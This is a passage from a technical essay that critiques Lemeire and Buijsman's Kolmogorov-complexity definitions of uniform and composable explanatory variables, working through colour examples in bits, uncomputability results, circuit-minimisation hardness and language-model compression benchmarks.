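*S* = *S*₁ ∩ *S*₂ and *K*(*S*) =⁺ *K*(*S*₁) + *K*(*S*₂|*S*₁\*)

The printed version calls *S*₁ and *S*₂ "subsets", which must mean subsets of the set of all inputs, because two subsets of *S* whose intersection is *S* would both equal *S*.

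Under Definition 8, the uniform variables *V*₁, ..., *Vₙ* are optimal for an explanation if their sets K-compose *S_G*. This means that each variable corresponds to one condition, the conditions together pick out exactly the inputs in *S_G*, and stating them separately adds no description length.

### What the definitions are meant to deliver

The pigeon pecks only at red targets. Lemeire and Buijsman regard scarlet, red and colour as uniform variables, so uniformity alone does not determine the level of abstraction. Under Definition 6, the right variable is red, because the set of red targets is larger than the set of scarlet ones, and the set of coloured targets is not contained in *S_b*. Listing the shades of red would describe the same set as "red", but at greater length. If the pigeon had pecked only at scarlet, *S_b* would contain only scarlet targets and scarlet would be the right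 variable.

Now let the pigeon respond to food and tickling too. Recognising red, food and a tickle takes three separate tests, so

*K*(stimulating) =⁺ *K*(red) + *K*(food|red\*) + *K*(tickle|red\*, food\*)

"Something stimulating" therefore decomposes, and when the pigeon pecks at a red target, it does so because the target is red. A full account of what makes the pigeon peck consists of three explanations joined by "or".

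This verdict can change with the classifier's inputs. Suppose researchers record from the pigeon's brain and find that targets, food and tickles all excite the same region just before a peck. If that signal is among the inputs, the classifier can recognise all three with one test, and "something stimulating" becomes uniform. Lemeire and Buijsman accept this and conclude that an explanation may depend on the features available to the classifier.

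Redow (red or yellow) decomposes into red and yellow, so the explanation for a peck at a red target is again "red". "Brightly coloured" is uniform, because its single threshold has a shorter description than a list of the bright colours.

They give two examples with shapes. Dividing the set of squares requires a criterion, such as a size that separates small squares from large ones. The tests for small and large squares must both include that size, which the test for squares does not need, so "square" is plausibly uniform. In the second example, they compose the set of big red rectangles from three variables: rectangles, big objects and red objects. Adding "quadrilaterals" would leave the intersection unchanged, but definition 7 excludes it because every rectangle is a quadrilateral and one set may not contain another. They rely on this clause, together with the condition on length, to prevent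 a drift towards ever more abstract variables.

These verdicts are all plausible, but the arguments for them are mostly informal and concern what a test would have to refer to. The arguments are easier to check using a small code that assigns each symbol a fixed length.

### Red and redow in bits

We divide the hues into 256 steps, numbered 0 to 255, so naming one hue takes 8 bits. We describe a set of hues as a list of intervals, each given by its two endpoints. Hue is circular, and the usual numbering puts red on both sides of zero, so we start at blue instead so that red is a single interval. We take red to run from 75 to 95, orange from 96 to 117 and yellow from 118 to 138.

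Describing red then takes two endpoints, or 16 bits. So does describing scarlet, because a narrower interval still has two endpoints. Suppose we cut red at an arbitrary point, say after 80. The first part takes 16 bits. The second begins where the first ends, so we only have to add its far endpoint, which takes another 8 bits. Together the parts take 24 bits, more than the 16 for the whole, so this cut does not decompose red.

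Redow consists of two intervals and takes 32 bits to describe. Red alone takes 16 bits, and yellow takes another 16 because the two have no boundary in common. Describing the parts separately takes exactly as many bits as describing the whole, so redow decomposes.

Brightness can have its own 256-step scale, on which the bright colours form one interval that takes 16 bits to specify. If we divide these colours into six hues that cover the hue scale, the first takes 32 bits, 16 for its hue interval and 16 for the brightness interval. Each of the other five adds only 8 bits, because it reuses the brightness interval and shares one hue boundary with its neighbour.

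| Set | Bits for the whole | Division | Bits for the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 16 | At an arbitrary hue | 24 |
| Redow | 32 | Red, yellow | 32 |
| Red or orange | 16 | Red, orange | 24 |
| Red, orange or yellow | 16 | Three colours | 32 |
| Brightly coloured | 16 | Six hues | 72 |

The paper's verdicts on scarlet, red, redow and bright colours all hold in this code. The rows with orange add a result that the paper does not discuss. "Red or orange" is as much of a unit as "red", because the two colours are neighbours and one interval covers both. Redow fails only because orange is missing from the middle. The behaviour of a pigeon trained on red, orange and yellow would have a single explanation, that the target had a hue in that range, although people have three words for it.

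### One set is not enough

Nobody seems to have published a criticism of these definitions. The objections below are new derivations, which the reader can check from the definitions alone, although some closely resemble objections that researchers in neighbouring fields have met.

The calculation above compared exact numbers of bits, but definition 4 requires only equality up to a constant, a condition that any single set meets trivially. Read literally, the definition makes red decomposable despite the gap of 8 bits. It also makes squares decomposable, because a particular size threshold adds a fixed number of bits.

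Of the two remedies, a family of sets and a tolerance in bits, the family looks promising at first. Suppose the hue scale has *N* steps, so that specifying an endpoint takes log *N* bits, and consider intervals whose endpoints follow no pattern. Describing an interval takes 2 log *N* bits, and describing the two parts made by an arbitrary cut takes 3 log *N*. With 65,536 steps, these are 32 and 48 bits, and the gap eventually exceeds any constant as the scale gets finer. Two separated intervals, like those of redow, take about 4 log *N* bits whether described as a whole or as parts. The definition therefore seems to give the intended results across the family.

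The wording of definition 4 causes a smaller problem. It requires "different and non-empty subsets", which allows one of them to be *S* itself. Let *S*₁ be all of *S*, and let *S*₂ contain only the first member of *S* in some fixed order. Their union is *S*. Given the test for *S*, a short program finds the first member by trying inputs in order until one passes. That program has the same length for every *S*, so every set with at least two members decomposes.

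This looks like an oversight, and requiring both subsets to be proper (smaller than *S*) fixes it. Definition 7 already has a similar requirement, that neither set may contain the other. The two requirements are equivalent when the union of the subsets is *S*, because a subset that contains the other must then equal *S*.

### Cutting an interval in the middle

Requiring the parts to be proper subsets does not fix the definition. Suppose red is cut in the middle, into 75 to 85 and 86 to 95. The lower half has two endpoints and takes 16 bits to describe. The upper half starts where the lower one stops and has the same number of hues or one fewer, so a fixed instruction can produce it from the lower half, with one more bit to say which of the two lengths applies. If the instruction and this bit take *k* bits together, the halves take 16 + *k* bits and the whole takes 16. On a scale with 65,536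 steps, the figures are 32 + *k* and 32. Because *k* does not grow with the scale, the two sides are equal up to a constant across the whole family, and every interval with at least two hues is K-decomposable. A cut in the middle adds only a constant because the endpoints already determine its position, whereas the position of an arbitrary cut has to be specified.

The paper's argument about squares fails for the same reason. Writing a size threshold as a number takes extra bits, and can take more on larger pictures, but a fixed instruction can divide the squares into those wider than half the picture and the rest without using a number.

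Bright colours also decompose, and into less contrived parts. In the HSV system, the value of a colour is the largest of its red, green and blue intensities. A colour is therefore bright, for a threshold *t*, if its red, green or blue intensity is at least *t*. The tests for green and blue reuse the *t* from the test for red and change only the primary, so describing the three parts together takes a constant amount more than describing the whole, whatever *t* is. This weakens Lemeire and Buijsman's contrast between brightness and redow, since the single number for brightness is itself shorthand for an "or".

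The additivity rule shows what these cases have in common. If *S* is the union of *S*₁ and *S*₂, then

*K*(*S*₁) + *K*(*S*₂|*S*₁\*) =⁺ *K*(*S*) + *K*(*S*₁, *S*₂|*S*\*)

The last term is the description length of the two parts given the shortest program for the whole. A set therefore decomposes whenever some short rule divides it. The rule for redow is to separate the runs of neighbouring hues, and the rule for red is to cut in the middle. Both rules are short, so the definition doesn't distinguish between them. Putting the first member in one part and the rest in the other is also a short rule, so every set with more than one member decomposes, whether or not it is an interval.

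Vereshchagin and Shen prove a closely related result for a different purpose. If the members of a finite set *A* are listed in order and the list is cut into 2ˢ equal parts, the part that contains *x* has complexity at most *K*(*A*) + *s*, plus a term of order log *s*, because it can be described by *A* and the part's number. Halving a set (*s* = 1) therefore adds at most a constant to its complexity. They conclude that when two descriptions of *x*, each consisting of a set and an index, have the same total length, we should prefer the one with the larger set, because a large set can always be cut down in this way but the step can't always be reversed.

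Definition 6 also favours large sets, but only among uniform ones. If every set with two or more members decomposes, only single-member sets are uniform, and the optimal explanation of any output is {*x*}. For the pigeon, the explanation would be that it pecked because it saw exactly this target in exactly this situation. Lemeire and Buijsman note that {*x*} guarantees that a uniform set always exists, and on a strict reading it is the only one. The minimal sufficient statistic usually avoids this outcome because, as *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out, {*x*} is sufficient but not minimal.

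### When several explanations are optimal

Even if the definition of uniformity is repaired so that red is a unit again, there may be more than one maximal uniform set. For example, a pigeon that pecks at anything red and at anything triangular might be shown a red triangle. "Red" and "triangular" are both uniform, neither contains the other, and their union decomposes, so both explanations are optimal. Lemeire and Buijsman seem to expect this, since they speak of fixing *S_G* as "one of the maximal non-K-decomposable subsets". Having two explanations is no great problem here, because either feature was enough to make the pigeon peck.

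However, the number can become very large. This problem is known from sufficient reasons, which are studied in logic-based work on explanations. A sufficient reason is a set of an input's feature values that guarantees the classifier's output whatever the other features are, but no longer does so if we drop any value. Fixing fewer values covers more inputs, so a sufficient reason gives a maximal set of the kind definition 6 asks for, within a language that can only list feature values. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) describes an image from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for which a decision tree's output has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. According to the paper, they are so diverse that deriving one is not informative enough.

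Choosing the largest set does not always help. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves this with an input of *n* binary features, all equal to 1. Fixing any half of the features guarantees the classifier's output, but fixing fewer does not. Every choice of half the features is therefore a sufficient reason, so 20 features give 184,756 sufficient reasons of the same size. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for questioning decision trees, also notes the ambiguity. The tool does not require its answers to be minimal in this sense, partly because an answer can stop being minimal when a user adds a constraint.

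*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) comes closer still to definition 6. An inflated explanation gives each feature a set of permitted values instead of a single value, and makes each set as large as it can be while still guaranteeing the output. In one of the paper's examples, a feature's value expands to the range from 3.4 to 6.6. There is no penalty for sets that take longer to describe. So if a pigeon pecks at red and yellow targets, and a feature records the target's colour, the permitted values are red and yellow, and the inflated explanation is redow. Making the sets as large as possible therefore gives, on its own, the result that Lemeire and Buijsman wanted to avoid. Their uniformity condition would exclude that result if the condition worked.

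### Problems with composition

Definition 7 has the same weakness as definition 4. Reversing the answers of a test adds only a constant to its description length, so a set and its complement (all the inputs outside it) are equally complex up to that constant. *S* is the intersection of *S*₁ and *S*₂ exactly when its complement is the union of theirs. A set is therefore K-composable when its complement decomposes into proper subsets, and any complement with two or more members decomposes this way.

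Some compositions are awkward even without such tricks. Red is the intersection of "hue at least 75" and "hue at most 95". In a code that allows one-sided limits, each of these takes 8 bits, so together they take 16, the same as red. Neither contains the other, and cutting either at an arbitrary point would take another 8 bits. So by definition 8, the best variables for explaining a peck at a red target include "hue at least 75", which is more abstract than red and also covers yellow and green. Lemeire and Buijsman say that the condition on length rules out more abstract variables, but it rules out only some of them, and not these two.

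One possible reply is that "red" is one variable and the two limits are two, and the paper also asks for the smallest number of variables. But Definition 7 needs two sets, neither containing the other, so strictly speaking a single variable cannot compose anything, and "red" could never be the answer. Suppose we add that a variable composes its own set. Definition 6 has already made *S_G* uniform, so the variable that stands for exactly *S_G* always qualifies, and no explanation can use fewer than one variable. The single variable "big red rectangle" then beats the combination of "big", "red" and "rectangle". Counting variables therefore cannot give both of the paper's intended results, which are one variable for red and three for the big red rectangle.

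Different combinations can also define the same set. Squares can be defined as rectangles that are also rhombuses, or as rectangles that are also kites (quadrilaterals with two pairs of equal neighbouring sides). *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) treats different minimal explanations of a decision as equivalent if they cover exactly the same inputs, and keeps one representative. Keeping only one is reasonable if only coverage matters, but the purpose of definition 8 is to choose among descriptions with the same coverage.

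### Possible repairs

The most direct repair is to fix a code and keep the constants. Lemeire and Buijsman allow for this by saying that another measure of description length could replace Kolmogorov complexity in their definitions. A set then decomposes if describing its parts takes no more bits than describing the whole. Suppose the code has a 3-bit instruction for halving an interval. Describing the halves of red then takes 19 bits and describing the whole takes 16, so red is a unit.

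The margin is thin, though. A slightly better code could save one bit on redow by always listing the lower interval first. The description of yellow given red would not get shorter, because the same code must also work for colours below red. Redow would then take 31 bits and its parts 32, so it would become a unit by a single bit. To prevent this, we have to ignore differences of 1 bit but count the 3-bit difference that keeps red a unit. A finer hue scale would not widen this margin, because neither difference depends on the scale.

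Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, also leave out small terms when they define how much new structure comes from combining two parts. They measure it as the complexity of the best model of the whole, given the best models of the parts, and assume that coding overheads are too small to affect the differences that matter. That assumption fails for the midpoint cut, where the difference consists entirely of overhead. Their measure also would not find the right cut, because it takes a division into parts as given. They conjecture that the true division is the one with the largest total of new structure over all the steps.

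The fixed code in their experiments suggests a second repair. It describes a string with replacement rules, such as letting *A* stand for 01 and *B* for *AA*, and adds a rule only if the estimated saving exceeds the number of bits needed to state the rule. One could likewise add a penalty of, say, 8 bits for each extra variable in an explanation.

A description's length must include 8 bits for every test it requires, in the whole as well as in the parts. If the 8 bits are added for each named variable instead, redow takes 40 bits (32 for its intervals and 8 for one name), while red and yellow take 48. Redow then counts as a unit, and so does "something stimulating", which needs one name where its parts need three. When the bits are added for each test, red requires one test and takes 24 bits, while its halves require two and take 35, including 3 bits for halving. Redow requires two tests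 and takes 48 bits whether it is described as a whole or in parts, or 47 with the better code. A tolerance of 5 bits then comfortably separates red from redow.

The charge thus gives a wider margin, but someone still has to decide what counts as one test. "Brightly coloured" takes one test and is a unit if brightness is a basic term of the code, but it takes three tests and decomposes if the code has only the intensities of the three primaries. "Something stimulating" changes from decomposing to being a unit once the code includes the signal from the pigeon's brain. Even redow would be a unit if the code had a basic term for it.

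Under a third repair, a variable stays whole unless dividing it shortens the description by some minimum number of bits. This removes the midpoint problem, because halving red saves nothing, but dividing redow saves nothing either. In Kolmogorov complexity, a division can never save more than a constant, because the tests for the two parts, joined by "or", already describe the whole. If the required saving exceeds that constant, no set ever decomposes. The largest uniform set inside *S_b* is then *S_b* itself, and the explanation of every positive output is that the input was one of those that get a positive output.

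The opposite requirement is that a variable counts as a unit only if it saves some minimum number of bits over every description in parts. This is no better than the tolerance in the first repair. Red saves only 3 bits over its shortest description in parts.

| Variable | Authors' verdict | Definition 4 with proper subsets | Fixed code with a charge for each test | Division only if it saves bits |
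|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet, red | Unit | Decomposes | Unit | Unit |
| Something stimulating | Decomposes | Decomposes | Decomposes, unless the code has one test for it | Unit |
| Redow | Decomposes | Decomposes | Decomposes, unless the code has one test for it | Unit |
| Brightly coloured | Unit | Decomposes | Unit, if the code has a brightness scale | Unit |
| Squares | Unit | Decomposes | Unit | Unit |

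The example of big red rectangles still partly works under the fixed code. The description is the same length whether it states the shape, size and colour separately or together, so the three variables do compose the set. But the code does not explain why we should prefer them to a single variable for the whole set.

Requiring a division to save bits works better when the division can shorten something other than the description of the set. In their work on learning decision trees from data, Fayyad and Irani derived a rule for cutting a numerical scale into intervals from the principle of minimum description length, which favors the model with the smallest sum of the bits for the model and the bits for the data given the model. The rule accepts a cut if encoding the recorded outcomes with it saves more bits than describing the cut takes.

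Suppose we show the pigeon 300 targets, a hundred each of red, orange and yellow, and it ignores the orange ones. Without any cuts, recording which targets it pecked at takes about 275 bits. Specifying cuts on either side of orange takes 16 bits, but the record then takes almost none, because every target in an interval has the same outcome. Cutting red in the middle saves no bits, so red stays whole however few bits the cut takes, and redow comes out as two separate intervals. But the result now depends on the targets as well as on the pigeon. If we had shown it no orange targets, a single interval from red to yellow would have fitted the record perfectly, and there would have been no reason to cut it.

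## Why Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, and what that rules out

The bit counts for red and redow came from a small code in which anyone can calculate the length of every description. Kolmogorov complexity accepts any program as a description, and no general method can find the length of the shortest one. Lemeire and Buijsman acknowledge this but think their definitions are usable anyway. Whether they are right depends on what we must know about programs to call a variable a unit or to say that it decomposes.

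### The Berry paradox as a proof

Take the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in fewer than twenty English words". There are only finitely many phrases of fewer than twenty words, so some integers have no such definition, and one of those integers is the smallest. But the phrase has twelve words, and it seems to define exactly that integer. This is the Berry paradox. A common diagnosis is that "definable in English" is too vague to pick out a number. "Output by a program" is precise, and with it the paradox turns into a proof that no program computes *K*:

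1. Suppose that some program *C* returns *K*(*x*) for every string *x*, and that *C* is a million bits long.
2. Write a new program *P* that goes through all strings in order of length, uses *C* to find the complexity of each, and outputs the first string whose complexity is at least two million.
3. *P* eventually finds one, because there are infinitely many strings and only finitely many programs shorter than two million bits.
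4. *P* consists of *C*, a loop that takes perhaps a thousand bits, and the number two million, which takes about 30 bits in self-delimiting form. Its total length is just over a million bits.
5. So a program of about a million bits outputs a string that no program shorter than two million bits can output. This is a contradiction, and *C* cannot exist.

A longer *C* would not help, because we could put a larger number in step 2, and doubling that number adds only about one bit to *P*. The argument also applies to programs that only return a lower bound on *K*(*x*). Such a program can always be correct, for example by answering 0 every time, which is useless, but if it is always correct, its answers can never be much larger than its own length.

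### Approaching the value from above

We can still search for short programs that output *x*. We run the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three steps each, and so on, so that a program that never halts does not block the others. Whenever a program halts with output *x*, we record its length if it is the shortest so far. The recorded length never increases, and it eventually reaches *K*(*x*) because the shortest program for *x* halts.

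But we have no general way to tell when the record has reached *K*(*x*). If it stands at 300 bits, many shorter programs are still running, and any of them may later halt with output *x*. There is no computable limit on how long we must wait for each string, because if there were, we could wait that long and read off *K*(*x*), which the Berry argument rules out.

Because Kolmogorov complexity cannot be computed, the halting problem is also unsolvable, meaning that no program can tell, for every program, whether it halts. If one could, we could compute the Kolmogorov complexity of *x* by discarding the programs that never halt, running the others in order of length, and stopping at the first that outputs *x*.

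### Chaitin's limit on proofs

The Berry argument rules out a method that computes the complexity of every string, but it leaves open whether we can know the complexity of particular strings. For any finite list of strings, there is a program that stores all the correct values in a table, though we may have no way to find out which table is correct. This applies to variables for digital images of a fixed size, since there are only finitely many sets of such images. For these variables, the question is whether someone could prove that a particular value is correct.

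Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can prove lower bounds on the complexity of individual strings only up to a fixed level. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a program to check any proof. If everything the system proves about complexity is true, there is a number *L* such that the system cannot prove "*K*(*x*) > *L*" for any string *x*.

The proof again uses a search. Suppose the axioms, proof checker and search loop together take 50,000 bits. The program generates every proof in turn until one ends in "*K*(*x*) > 100,000" for some particular *x*, then outputs that *x*. Including the number 100,000 adds about 25 bits. If the search succeeded, a program of about 50,025 bits would output a string whose complexity is greater than 100,000. The search therefore never succeeds, so the system contains no such proof.

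Yet nearly all the unprovable statements are true. Among strings of a million bits, the fraction with a complexity of 100,000 bits or less is below 2⁻⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹. If we toss a coin a million times, we can be practically certain that the resulting string has a complexity above 100,000 bits, but we cannot prove it in this system. We could add the statement as a new axiom, but the axiom would have to contain the whole string, which would make the system about a million bits longer. Better mathematicians, human or artificial, could not prove it in the original system, because the result covers every proof that the system allows.

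Some exact values below the limit are provable. To prove that *K*(*x*) = 20 on a particular machine, one has to give a 20-bit program that outputs *x* and show that none of the roughly one million shorter programs does. Running a program that halts shows whether it outputs *x*, but each program that doesn't halt needs its own proof that it never will. This may be feasible for a toy machine. For a test of 300 bits, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ shorter programs, so the search would be hopeless even if Chaitin's limit were far higher. This may be the case for a simple variable such as red. The complexity of a trained network with millions of parameters may well exceed the limit itself.

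### What a verdict on a variable requires

A working program gives an upper bound on complexity, but a lower bound requires an argument that no shorter program exists. Both verdicts in Lemeire and Buijsman's theory depend on lower bounds.

To show that a set decomposes into two parts, we have to show that testing for the parts takes no more bits than testing for the whole, apart from a difference we have agreed to ignore. We can write tests for the parts and count their bits. But if the whole has a much shorter test that nobody has found, the set does not decompose into these parts. So we also need a lower bound on the complexity of the whole.

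To show instead that the set is uniform, we can write a test for the whole set, but we must also show that every pair of parts needs more bits than the whole. That requires a lower bound for every division. The 21 hues of red in the small code can be split into two non-overlapping parts in 1,048,575 ways, and in many more if the parts may overlap.

Better compression can change the verdict on whether a set decomposes, in either direction. Suppose the best known test for a set takes 500 bits, and the best known tests for two of its parts take 500 bits in total. The set seems to decompose. If someone then finds a 450-bit test for the whole, the set looks like a unit. If someone later finds tests for the parts that total 450 bits, it seems to decompose again. All these figures are correct upper bounds, but they don't establish whether the set decomposes.

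The case against redow has this weakness, because it rests on nobody having found a single measure for red and yellow. Someone who knew colours only by hue might have made the same case against grouping bright colours together, before learning of the brightness scale.

Counting gives lower bounds on program length for most divisions, but not all. For more than 99.9% of the non-overlapping divisions of red, deriving the parts from the test for red takes a program of at least ten bits. But a set decomposes if a short program can derive the parts of even one division, and the remaining divisions include any that follow a very short rule.

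One can show that a set decomposes by giving a short rule that divides it, as the halving argument did for the printed definition. This does not require a lower bound on the complexity of the whole set. But the halving argument relies on the additivity rule, whose unspecified constant may be larger than the few bits of tolerance in the repaired definitions.

### Checking that two tests agree

If someone offers a shorter program for a string, we can run it and compare its output with the string. Even this check is impossible in general for a variable that applies to infinitely many inputs, because we would have to compare two tests on every input.

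No method can decide in every case whether two tests agree on all numbers, because such a method would solve the halting problem. Given a test *T* for a set of numbers and any program *q*, we can build a second test that takes a number *n* and first runs *q* for *n* steps. If *q* has not halted by then, the second test gives the same answer as *T*, and otherwise it gives the opposite answer. The two tests agree on every number exactly when *q* never halts, so deciding whether they agree would also decide whether *q* halts.

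It can still be easy to prove that two particular programs always give the same answer. For example, one program might test whether a number is divisible by four by dividing it, and another by checking whether its last two binary digits are 0. A short proof shows that their answers always match. If the set of inputs is finite, one can in principle try them all, but there are often too many. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with 8 bits for each of the three primaries, can take 2¹²⁰⁴²²⁴ forms.

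In *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes that people at least knew how most well-designed programs were supposed to work, whereas with neural networks we can mostly only look at inputs and outputs. So when someone proposes a short description of what a network recognises, there may be no design to reason from, and a description that matches the network on a sample of pictures may not match it on the rest.

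### The authors' reply

Lemeire and Buijsman respond to the problem of uncomputability by saying that the shortest program is "indisputable" in many cases, and that in harder cases one can compare candidate explanations without finding the best one.

The first reply is convincing when a rough figure is enough. The string that repeats "0001" 250 times clearly has a short program, but the shortest one is harder to identify. One candidate repeats the pattern. Another divides 1 by 15 and prints the first 1,000 binary digits after the point, which are the same string. Either could be shorter, depending on the machine's instructions. A few bits don't matter if we only want to know whether the string is simple, but they could matter in the small code, where red counted as a unit by only 3 bits. The intuitive answer about squares was also wrong, because a program can divide the set without stating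 a size.

In their second and more useful reply, they concede that the shortest program is not obvious for a network trained to detect objects, and propose comparing given descriptions, as philosophers compare given explanations. Suppose that two tests pick out the same set, and that one takes 400 bits and the other 500 in the same language. The 500-bit test is then certainly not the shortest description, and the complexity of the set is at most 400 bits. Similarly, "red" is a better description than a list of all the shades of red, because it is shorter and describes the same targets.

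But the comparison does not show that 400 bits is the minimum or that the set is uniform. It is also less conclusive when the tests are for two different sets. If the shortest known test takes 400 bits for one set and 500 for another, the second set could still be simpler, because it may have an undiscovered test of 300 bits. Comparing candidates can therefore eliminate wordy descriptions of a set already chosen. Red and redow are different sets, and the choice between them depends on whether redow is a unit.

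### Limiting the running time

The search for the shortest program has no definite stopping point because some programs may run for any length of time. If we allow only programs that finish within *t* steps, the search becomes finite. The time-bounded complexity *K*ᵗ(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* within *t* steps. We can compute it by running, for *t* steps each, all programs no longer than *x* plus a small allowance. This also gives a true lower bound on *K*ᵗ(*x*), since every shorter program has either stopped without outputting *x* or run out of time.

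The measured complexity depends on the time limit *t*. The first 1,000 binary digits of π have low complexity only if *t* gives a short program enough time to compute them. Increasing *t* never raises the complexity, and for a large enough *t* it equals *K*(*x*), but there is no way to know in general when *t* is large enough.

Leonid Levin's measure Kt needs no chosen time limit because it counts running time as well as program length. It minimises the length of the program plus the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling the running time adds only one bit. At a billion steps per second, a 100-bit program that runs for a billion years has a score of about 185 bits, while a 200-bit program that finishes in one second has a score of about 230. The first program therefore scores better, even though nobody could wait for it to finish. Kt is computable, because a search can stop any program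 whose total already exceeds the best one found, but the obvious search takes exponential time.

### Limiting the language

Another way to get a computable measure is to use a language so restricted that every description gives an answer, such as decision trees or the small code for hues. But such languages miss regularities. Lemeire and Buijsman mention the black squares of a chessboard, which a program can describe with one rule (the row and column numbers add up to an even number). A decision tree that can only compare the row and the column with fixed numbers has to separate the squares one by one. If it takes 6 bits to name a square, a list of all 32 black squares takes 192 bits. Two lists of 16 take the same total, so the black squares decompose even though one short rule covers them.

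Boolean circuits are less restricted. They combine binary inputs through "and", "or" and "not" gates, and can express any test on a fixed number of binary features. The size of the smallest circuit for a set is a natural substitute for *K*(*S*). Finding that size is called the Minimum Circuit Size Problem, or MCSP. The input is a complete table of the test's answers and a number *s*, and the question is whether a circuit with at most *s* gates gives all those answers. With 20 features, the table has about a million entries.

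### How hard the computable versions are

MCSP and the corresponding problem for time-bounded complexity, called MINKT, both belong to NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time (within some fixed power of the input's length). *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) notes that membership in NP is easy to see for MINKT. A computer can check a proposed program by running it and comparing its output with the given string.

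Finding a solution to MCSP or MINKT may be much harder than checking one, but nobody has proved this for either problem. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, both are easy. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, which Fortnow posted on Computational Complexity on 3 December 2026, describes P versus NP as still open. The evidence that MCSP and MINKT are hard therefore depends on unproven assumptions.

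Much of the evidence that the minimum circuit size problem (MCSP) is hard comes from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert, and modern encryption depends on such functions. *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions* (Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets, 2026) notes that MCSP has no polynomial-time solution if one-way functions exist. Under the same assumption, Allender and Hirahara prove that it is hard to estimate circuit size, or time-bounded complexity, even to within a factor of almost *n*, where *n* is the length of the input. The time-bounded complexity of a string is at most about *n*, so such an estimate would hardly distinguish simple strings from random ones.

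Researchers have tried since the 1970s to settle whether MCSP is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. The question was still open when Goldberg and colleagues wrote in June 2026, and MCSP is not among the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (October 2026). Goldberg and colleagues describe a 2025 result by Hirahara and Rahul Ilango that approximating the minimum circuit size within a constant factor is NP-hard if several strong assumptions hold. *SAT Reduces to the Minimum Circuit Size Problem with a Random Oracle* (Ilango, 2023) had given other evidence of hardness, for a version in which circuits can also consult a random function.

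One argument that small circuits are hard to find no longer holds. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (July 2026) relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas takes exponential time. By November, an algorithm had refuted that hypothesis. Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), expects that the algorithm will never beat the methods people already use in practice, so the refutation does not provide a usable way to find small circuits.

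A variant called Partial-MCSP is often closer to the task of explaining a classifier. The input is a list of examples with their answers, rather than a complete table, and the question is whether a small circuit fits them all. Researchers have already proved this version NP-hard. Exact answers may still be possible in small cases, since Fortnow notes that good tools now solve many practical instances of NP-complete problems.

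### Compressors and language models

People usually estimate complexity with a compressor such as gzip, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives frequent symbols shorter codes. The compressed file and the decompressor together form a program for the original, so their combined length is an upper bound on *K*. The bound can be very loose. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but gzip finds no repetition worth using in them.

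A language model can also serve as a compressor. It predicts each symbol from the previous ones, and arithmetic coding then gives well-predicted symbols short codes. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods on a 74-byte (592-bit) sequence made of number ranges and a repeated passage. Gzip makes the sequence longer, a language model compresses it to 416 bits, and a program in a small special-purpose language takes 320 bits. But the receiver needs the same language model to decompress the file. For a model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each, that would add 128 billion bits, unless a shorter description of the model is available. The 416 bits are therefore better understood as an upper bound on the sequence's complexity given the model.

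The KoLMogorov Test gives a language model a sequence, and the model has to write the shortest program that outputs it. The sequences come from audio recordings, Wikipedia text, human DNA and randomly generated programs. Running the model's program shows whether it outputs the sequence. If it does, the compression score is the program's length divided by the sequence's length. If it doesn't, the original sequence replaces the program in this calculation, so a wrong program cannot improve the score. One extra bit records whether the program or the original sequence was used.

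Llama-3.1-405B's programs failed to reproduce the natural sequences 78% of the time, and GPT-4o's failed 40% of the time. On the synthetic sequences, Llama's programs failed about two thirds of the time, and the paper gives GPT-4o's failure rate as 45% in one place and 55% in another. Some wrong programs were too simple to produce the sequence, while other answers repeated the input in a needlessly complicated way. Yoran and colleagues also trained much smaller models on a million pairs of programs and sequences. These models compressed new synthetic sequences better than gzip but did poorly on real data.

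Those models are old as of late 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But a better model would still give only upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity. Even for the synthetic sequences, the program that generated a sequence may not be the shortest one that outputs it.

Compressors can also miss a simpler test for the same variable. To estimate *K*("brightly coloured"), we could compress the code of a test that checks six hues separately. Gzip would shorten the repeated parts of the code but would not find that a single threshold on brightness gives the same results. A language model that writes programs might suggest the threshold. We would then have to show that the two tests agree on every colour, which is easy with a few thousand colours. The equivalent check is much harder when the variable is a pattern in photographs.

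## How the verdict depends on the programming language

Even someone who could compute Kolmogorov complexity would first have to choose a programming language, because the length of the shortest program depends on the instructions the language offers. Lemeire and Buijsman mention this and reply that the choice changes complexities by at most a constant. They don't say how large the constant is, and for everyday variables it is much larger than the differences their definitions are meant to detect.

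### The invariance theorem

Let *U* and *V* be two universal machines. Since *U* can simulate *V*, there is a string *t* that makes *U* treat whatever follows it as a program for *V*. In other words, *t* is an interpreter for *V* written in *U*'s language. If *t* is the shortest such interpreter, then for every string *x*

*K_U*(*x*) ≤ *K_V*(*x*) + *l*(*t*)

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the proof in a few lines. Let *p* be a shortest program for *x* on *V*. Then *t* followed by *p* is a program of *l*(*t*) + *K_V*(*x*) bits that makes *U* output *x*, so the shortest program for *x* on *U* cannot be longer than that.

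The same argument works with *U* and *V* exchanged, so the two complexities differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter. This length is the translation constant, *c*. The interpreters do not depend on *x*, so *c* is the same for every string.

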